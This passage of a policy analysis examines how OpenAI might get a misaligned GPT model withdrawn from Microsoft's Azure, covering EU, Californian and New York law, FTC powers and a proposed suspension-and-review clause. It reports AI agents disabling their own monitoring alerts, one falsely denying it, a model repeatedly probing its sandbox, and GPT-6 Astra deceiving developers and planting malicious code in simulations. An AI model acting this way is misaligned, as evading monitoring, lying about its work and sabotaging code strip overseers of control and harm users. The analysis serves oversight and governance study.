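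The Commission would normally start by gathering information. It can demand documents and evaluate the model itself, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it asks for anything. If the provider offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can accept the offer and make it binding. The article uses the word "request", but a company that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Microsoft, 3% would be more than $8 billion.

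The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, came into force on July 27 of that year. According to The National Law Review, it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. Those duties are separate from the rules for general-purpose models, and the amendments appear to have left Article 93 unchanged. The Commission has not announced any use of Article 93.

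Article 93 applies to providers, which the Act defines as companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and place it on the market under their own name or trademark. OpenAI develops GPT-6.2 Astra, and Microsoft sells it as an OpenAI model, so OpenAI is almost certainly the provider even when a customer buys it through Azure. The Act's separate category for distributors covers companies that distribute AI systems, not models, so a company that resells somebody else's model has no obvious place in Article 93.

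Microsoft could become the provider of a modified OpenAI model, and so responsible for that version, if it retrained the model heavily enough. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally counts as the provider of the new version if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Microsoft's framework uses the same fraction, presumably for this reason. Ordinary fine-tuning would leave OpenAI responsible for the base model.

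If the Commission asked OpenAI to recall a model that Microsoft wanted to keep, OpenAI would have to pass the request on to a company it may have no right to command. It could be fined for failing to complete the recall even though it had tried. However, a formal request would give OpenAI a much stronger argument than its own safety finding. Commercial contracts usually require both parties to obey the law, and Microsoft would take a considerable risk by continuing to sell the model in Europe after the Commission had asked for its recall.

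OpenAI could help bring about such a request, because providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Both companies have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary when its systemic risk becomes unacceptable. The commitment gives OpenAI a documented reason to act, but it concerns the provider's own models and doesn't settle what a licensee must do.

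European authorities have more direct power over Microsoft's finished products. Copilot is an AI system that Microsoft provides under its own name, whichever model it uses. National authorities can order an AI system to be withdrawn or recalled if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. They could therefore act against Copilot without going through OpenAI, although such an order would not necessarily remove the model from Foundry.

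A regulator's order against OpenAI may not stop Microsoft from offering services that use OpenAI's technology. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, stayed available there. The authority acted under privacy law rather than AI safety law.

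A recall under Article 93 would apply only in the EU. Microsoft could keep running the model in Virginia for American customers, though it might be reluctant to explain the European recall to them.

### California, New York and the FTC

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not give the state power to recall a model.

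One kind of incident that developers must report to California is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would have to report this if it discovered it in a model on Azure. The duty falls on the company that trained the model, so Microsoft would not have to report an OpenAI model just because it sold it, and nothing in the law would make Microsoft stop selling it.

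SB 53 can make a developer's own promises enforceable. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a separate framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. In it, OpenAI says it may assess risks after deployment as well as before, using sources such as post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents. If OpenAI promised in the framework to withdraw unsafe models, California could fine it for breaking that promise, but OpenAI could not make the promise on Microsoft's behalf.

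A stronger California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The bill covered only models and modified versions that the developer controlled, so it would probably not have required OpenAI to be able to shut down copies on Microsoft's servers.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped that ban when they brought the text closer to California's law, and the final version does not give the state power to recall a model.

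The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has the best record of any American body of getting models deleted. In 2021 it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models that the company had developed with users' photos. It imposed similar terms in 2022 on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. Both cases involved improperly collected data, and neither concerned a large language model.

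The FTC could act against Microsoft directly, because the agency's authority does not depend on who developed a model. If OpenAI had sent Microsoft evidence of sabotage and Microsoft kept assuring customers that the model was safe, the FTC might have a deception case. That would be a new use of the agency's powers, and Microsoft could answer that its own tests had found nothing.

### Altman and Brockman's proposed limits

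On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

The proposal concerns developing more capable models. The reported terms don't cover models that a laboratory has already licensed to another company, and they don't include a body that could recall one. It is also unclear whether a company like Microsoft would have to sign as a developer of its own models, as a host of other companies' models, or at all.

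Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would not detect misalignment either, because a deceptive model and an honest one could have the same score. A misaligned model within the agreed limit would therefore comply, just as the old AGI clause would not have covered a misaligned model that was insufficiently capable. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate.

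An agreement among laboratories could still include rules for licensed copies. For example, the signatories could promise to license their weights only to companies that accept a recall clause. OpenAI could seek such a clause without its competitors' consent, but Microsoft would have to agree to it.

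## How a disagreement over a misaligned model would unfold

No recall clause is public, a court would probably side with Microsoft, and no regulator clearly has the power to clear a model off Microsoft's servers. OpenAI would therefore depend heavily on persuasion. To get a misaligned model off Azure completely, it would need four things to go right:

1. OpenAI finds the fault.
2. OpenAI tells Microsoft, in enough detail for Microsoft to check.
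3. Microsoft accepts the evidence, or a court or regulator compels it to act.
4. Microsoft removes the model from Copilot and withdraws fine-tuned copies, as well as taking it out of the Foundry catalogue.

A failure at any step leaves the model running somewhere. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of success once the previous ones had succeeded, the chance of complete removal would be about 41%. The 80% is arbitrary, but the example shows how someone could find every step plausible and still doubt that the model would be completely removed.

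### Agents that switched off their monitors

OpenAI does look for misalignment in its models, and in October 2026 it published two examples. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes both. They involved agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. On October 3, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, the office chat program, and it took this as a reason to silence the alerts. OpenAI discovered the other case on October 6. An agent migrating a program removed the program's link to a monitoring system so that the result would match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not.

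Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, which presumably means the agents were trying too hard to finish their tasks and weren't trying to escape oversight. But it admitted it had no satisfying explanation, and it is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

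OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn a model over these incidents, and there is no sign that they affected Azure. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that they happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not class them among its most severe incidents. Prokerala's *OpenAI flags AI misalignment as agents turned off safety alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said they had affected nobody outside the company and promised extra reviews and stricter safety requirements.

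If OpenAI had taken this evidence to Microsoft and asked it to stop selling a model, Microsoft could reasonably have pointed out that the instructions were ambiguous, that a careful administrator wouldn't give a coding agent permission to turn off security alerts, and that OpenAI itself had called the behaviour possibly benign. OpenAI's best reply would have been that ambiguous instructions don't explain the model's false denial. But language models also misreport their own work by mistake, so competent engineers could look at the same logs and disagree.

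### Stronger evidence, and what OpenAI did with it

Test results that compare a model with its predecessors are harder to dismiss than two incidents. OpenAI had such results when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its limits while pursuing a task. Microsoft could in principle rerun tests like these on its own copy of a model to check the scores.

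Evidence from a neutral body would be better still. On September 28 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, and at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. Jackson says the model invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which may mean it would behave better in real work. Robert Kirk of the institute still found the behaviour concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

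GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for more than three weeks by then, including on Azure, and neither company is reported to have withdrawn it. But IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI halted access to another model, which only its own staff were using. That model kept trying to get around the restrictions of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, where earlier systems had tended to stop. OpenAI studied the failures, added new tests, improved the model's alignment on long tasks and rebuilt parts of its monitoring. It then brought the model back with restrictions.

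| Finding | Who was using the model | Known response |
|---|---|---|
| Agents weakened monitoring in October 2026 | OpenAI's staff | More reviews and stricter requirements |
| A model kept probing its sandbox | OpenAI's staff, in a limited trial | Access halted, then restored with restrictions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly on alignment tests | Nobody outside OpenAI, as far as is known | Release cancelled |
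| GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks in simulations | Customers on several clouds | No reported withdrawal |

OpenAI seems to have acted most firmly when no paying customers depended on the model, though four cases are too few to establish a rule, and they differed in severity. The pattern is understandable, since cancelling a launch disrupts far fewer people than removing a product they already use. But if OpenAI asked Microsoft to remove a model over evidence no worse than the institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra, Microsoft could ask why OpenAI had kept selling Astra.

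OpenAI may also find a fault late or not at all. It missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments before they attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The models had also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and an account on another service. OpenAI could inspect the systems where all this began, but it can't see how its models behave for customers on Azure.

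### What OpenAI would tell Microsoft

OpenAI would probably tell Microsoft about a serious fault, if only because it publishes many of its misalignment findings. It published the October cases within 17 days of the first one. But Jackson criticises it for apparently waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

To check a warning from OpenAI, Microsoft would need the prompts that triggered the behaviour, the model's recorded reasoning and probably some account of how OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI might hesitate to give all this to a competitor. Microsoft tells investors that many of the partners who supply its AI technology also compete with it. No published term requires OpenAI to report a fault to Microsoft, although the full contract may well contain such a term.

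The most likely failure is that OpenAI discloses only part of what it knows. It might reveal enough to alarm Microsoft's lawyers but too little to convince its engineers. Microsoft would then run its own tests, find less evidence of misalignment than OpenAI had, and conclude that OpenAI was exaggerating.

### Copies outside the catalogue

Even if Microsoft agreed to act, removing the model from its own products would be harder than removing it from Foundry. GitHub Copilot alone has more than 50 million users, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. But Copilot also offers models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot, xAI and Microsoft, so Microsoft could remove one GPT model and leave customers plenty of choice. Microsoft's own engineers would have to switch too. In the summer of 2026, Jay Parikh, who runs its CoreAI engineering group, told staff to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6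 Sol by default in Copilot.

Products built around a modified GPT model would take longer to move to a replacement. If Microsoft had trained a model further to work in Excel, for example, it would have to repeat that training on the new model and test the result. Customers with fine-tuned copies would have to do the same work at their own expense. Some would ask for more time, which would be reasonable, especially if they ran the model in a hospital or a payment system.

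Microsoft warns investors about this kind of pressure in general terms. It says that customers run complex systems acquired over many years, so it may be unable to drop a product or feature "solely because a more secure alternative is available". The warning covers security in all its software, but it fits AI models well. If Microsoft agreed to withdraw a model, it could probably close the catalogue entry within days, but finding and replacing every other copy could take months.

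### What Microsoft stands to lose

Bloomberg estimates that Microsoft depends on OpenAI for about 70% of its AI revenue. The $24.1 billion that Microsoft received from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 is a disclosed figure, but Microsoft's total AI revenue for that year is an estimate. Microsoft has disclosed the size of its AI business only twice, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg assumed that the business had kept growing at the 123% annual rate reported in March, which put the year's total at roughly $34 billion, so OpenAI's share would be 71%.

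The estimate starts from a "run rate" of about $37 billion, which is the revenue of a short period scaled up to a full year. If that period was the whole quarter from January to March, steady growth of 123% a year does give a total of about $34 billion. If it was March alone, the total would be nearer $32 billion and OpenAI's share about 75%. Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, divides by the run rate itself in *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70%* and gets about 65%. It is also unclear whether Microsoft counts everything OpenAI pays for as AI revenue, so around 70% is only a reasonable guess.

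The figure measures what OpenAI pays Microsoft, much of it for computing, and not what Microsoft earns by selling GPT models to others. Microsoft could remove a GPT model from Foundry without losing any of OpenAI's computing payments. By Bloomberg's estimate, the rest of Microsoft's AI business brought in about $10 billion, or 3% of its total revenue of $331.8 billion. That presumably includes Copilot and all the models in Foundry, so a single GPT model would account for only part of it, and many of that model's users would move to another model on Azure.

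Microsoft's stake in OpenAI matters more. CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI* puts the 27% holding at $135 billion. If a scandal over a dangerous model reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, Microsoft would lose $13.5 billion on paper, more than a year of that other AI revenue. Microsoft therefore has a strong reason to prevent an accident, but also a reason to prefer a quiet repair, because a public withdrawal might lower OpenAI's value too.

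Microsoft has alternatives to any one GPT model. In June 2026 it announced its own advanced models, which *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) presented as a step away from reliance on OpenAI. It has also committed $5 billion to Anthropic. But Parikh steered engineers towards GPT-5.6 Sol on the grounds that OpenAI's models gave Microsoft more value for its AI spending. Microsoft pays OpenAI no royalties, so replacing a GPT model with a competitor's could raise its costs even if customers noticed no difference.

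Liability would push Microsoft towards caution. Microsoft warns that actual or perceived security flaws could lead customers to seek contractual or other remedies against it. A written warning from OpenAI would make those claims considerably stronger. If the model later damaged a customer's systems, Microsoft would have to explain why it had overruled the model's developer. Its own clean test results would help, but they might not persuade a jury.

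### What OpenAI stands to lose

Microsoft and OpenAI are among each other's largest business partners, and OpenAI could not easily threaten to take its business elsewhere because it has promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Even if everything it paid Microsoft last year was for Azure, that commitment would take more than ten years to use up at the same rate, though OpenAI's spending is growing quickly. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, according to the filing that Zitron quotes.

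OpenAI's reputation would be at risk whatever it did. If it stayed silent and the model caused harm on Azure, customers would blame OpenAI because its name is on the model. If it warned the public and turned out to be wrong, it would have damaged its own product and embarrassed its partner. Microsoft might even sue. OpenAI would therefore probably begin with a private request and go public only if that failed, which could delay any public warning by days or weeks.

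### If both companies agree

Neither company has described how it would handle such a dispute, so any account must rely on their incentives and past conduct. In the simplest case, Microsoft examines OpenAI's evidence and finds it convincing. OpenAI's legal powers would then hardly matter, because Microsoft controls the servers and already has procedures to stop new customers from choosing the model, warn existing ones, move as many as possible to a safer version and retire the original.

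The companies would still argue about how quickly to withdraw the model. OpenAI might want it gone in a day, while Microsoft would be hearing from banks that needed a month. They might also disagree about who should pay for customers' retraining. These are ordinary commercial problems, and Microsoft would probably remove the model from its catalogue within days or weeks. Fine-tuned copies would be the most likely to remain in use after that, since removing them would cost customers the most.

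### If Microsoft thinks filters are enough

Microsoft might accept that the model had a fault but believe it could contain the problem. It took roughly this approach with Bing's erratic chatbot in 2023, when it shortened conversations and kept the product running. Containment could work well for agents like those in the October cases. An agent without permission to change monitoring settings can't turn off the alerts, regardless of why it tries.

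Containment is much less convincing for a model that hides sabotage in otherwise good code. Suppose the model does this in one task in 10,000. Even if Microsoft could recognise every act of sabotage, it would have a 37% chance of seeing none in 10,000 test tasks. It would need to run about 30,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. Customers who ran ten million tasks a month would receive about 1,000 pieces of sabotaged code in that time. If the model could tell when it was being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often seemed to, even 30,000 clean results would be weak evidence that it didn't sabotage customers' code.

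The companies could make progress by agreeing on a test before either saw the results. OpenAI could supply the prompts that had triggered the fault, and Microsoft could run them with its filters on. If the sabotage got past the filters, Microsoft would have few arguments left for using the model. If the filters caught it, OpenAI might accept some continued use. This test would not work if the fault appeared rarely and had no known trigger. In that case, Microsoft would probably keep using the model with extra restrictions, and OpenAI would have to decide whether to warn customers publicly.

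### If Microsoft suspects a commercial motive

The worst version of the dispute would be about trust. Microsoft and OpenAI compete for the same customers, OpenAI no longer earns a share of Microsoft's sales, and Microsoft previously had reason to fear that OpenAI would declare AGI early for financial gain. A request to remove a popular model from Azure could look to Microsoft like another attempt to improve OpenAI's position. OpenAI might also be suspicious of Microsoft. The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent* notes that Microsoft has been promoting open-weight models and warning against a few proprietary models capturing the value of whole industries.

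OpenAI could show that its safety concern was sincere by removing the model from its own products first and accepting the loss of sales. The loss would be real, since some users responded to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra by promising to switch to Anthropic, according to Jackson. OpenAI could also offer Microsoft a replacement at the same time as everyone else and let Microsoft's researchers inspect the raw evidence. A company using safety as a pretext would be unlikely to do all of this.

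These steps would be less persuasive if OpenAI had a newer model ready to sell. OpenAI would then lose little by withdrawing the old model everywhere, and might even sell the new one faster, while Azure customers bore the cost of moving. Microsoft could reasonably suspect a commercial motive, even if it was wrong. The model would probably stay on Azure until an outsider whom both companies trusted had examined it or it had visibly harmed someone.

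### Whether OpenAI should have a right of recall

A unilateral right of recall would let OpenAI, on its judgment alone, make Microsoft stop running a model. The main argument for it is that OpenAI knows more about the model. OpenAI chose the training data and the rewards, can compare the model with its close relatives, and has seen failures that it may not want to publish. Microsoft has only the finished model and its own tests. The October cases weaken this argument somewhat, because OpenAI had all these advantages and still couldn't explain what its agents had done. Microsoft also knows more than OpenAI about how customers use the model and which filters are in place.

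The need for speed is a better argument. A model that is sabotaging software does more damage every day, and a negotiation between two large companies could take weeks. Recalling a safe model is also easier to reverse than leaving a dangerous one running. Microsoft can switch the safe model back on, but nobody can reliably undo a security breach at a hospital. If OpenAI thought there was a 5% chance that the model was dangerous, stopping it would be worthwhile whenever the harm a dangerous model would do was more than 20 times the harm from the disruption.

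The main problem with the right to withdraw a model is that OpenAI would make the decision, while Microsoft and its customers would bear most of the disruption. OpenAI would be tempted to recall too readily, particularly if some of those customers then moved to its own API. Without the right, Microsoft is tempted to keep the model in use too long, because it earns money from the model while much of the harm may fall on others. Neither company is well placed to weigh the disruption of a recall fairly against the harm of leaving the model in use.

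Customers have their own objection. A bank that has spent a year building a service on a GPT model would not want a company it has no contract with to be able to shut the service down overnight. Some customers would choose a different model to avoid the risk. But they already accept that Microsoft can retire a model in an emergency, so they mainly object to a second company having that power, and to its possible motives.

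Jackson argues that no private company should decide whether a powerful model is safe enough for the public, and that governments should be able to assess models before release. He worries that companies facing commercial pressure will release dangerous models. A right of recall would only let OpenAI remove such models, so his argument is better read as a reason not to rely on that right alone than as a reason to deny it to OpenAI. OpenAI might fail to recall a dangerous model that was profitable, just as it might release one it should have held back.

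On balance, the case for letting OpenAI stop a model quickly is stronger than the case for letting it keep the model off Azure indefinitely. Speed matters most in the first few days, when the evidence is incomplete. After that, someone else has time to check OpenAI's claims, and the risk that OpenAI is using safety as a pretext for commercial aims is a good reason to insist on that check.

### A short suspension and an outside review

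The two companies could write that distinction into their contract. OpenAI would send Microsoft a written finding, and Microsoft would have to suspend the model within, say, 48 hours. Independent experts would then have two or three weeks to examine evidence from both sides. If they upheld the finding, the model would stay off Azure. If they didn't, Microsoft could restore it, and OpenAI might have to compensate Microsoft and its customers. The payment would discourage OpenAI from using safety as a pretext, but if it were too large, OpenAI might hesitate to report a real danger.

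OpenAI's handling of the model that kept probing its sandbox suggests that suspending a model can be useful. Halting access gave the company time to study the failures, and the model came back with better monitoring. But that was a limited trial inside one company, whereas a suspension on Azure would interrupt many businesses at once. Microsoft would need a replacement ready, and the replacement might have the same fault. Jackson reports that OpenAI has said it will build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI is working on the safety failings, but models with the same base could plausibly share a flaw.

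Three weeks might also be too short for the experts to reach a conclusion. OpenAI has access to everything about its own agents, and on October 20 it still couldn't explain what one of them had done on October 3. If the experts were equally unsure about a model on Azure, the contract would have to specify whether to restore the model by default. Restoring it would favour Microsoft and leave a possible danger in use. Keeping it suspended would give OpenAI most of the power of a permanent recall, because OpenAI would only need to raise a doubt that nobody could resolve.

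The clause would also have to cover Copilot, fine-tuned copies and any models Microsoft had trained on the suspect model's outputs, or much of the risk would remain. Amazon would need to accept a similar clause for the copies it sells. Otherwise Azure customers could move to the same model on another cloud during the suspension, and Microsoft would lose business without making anyone safer.
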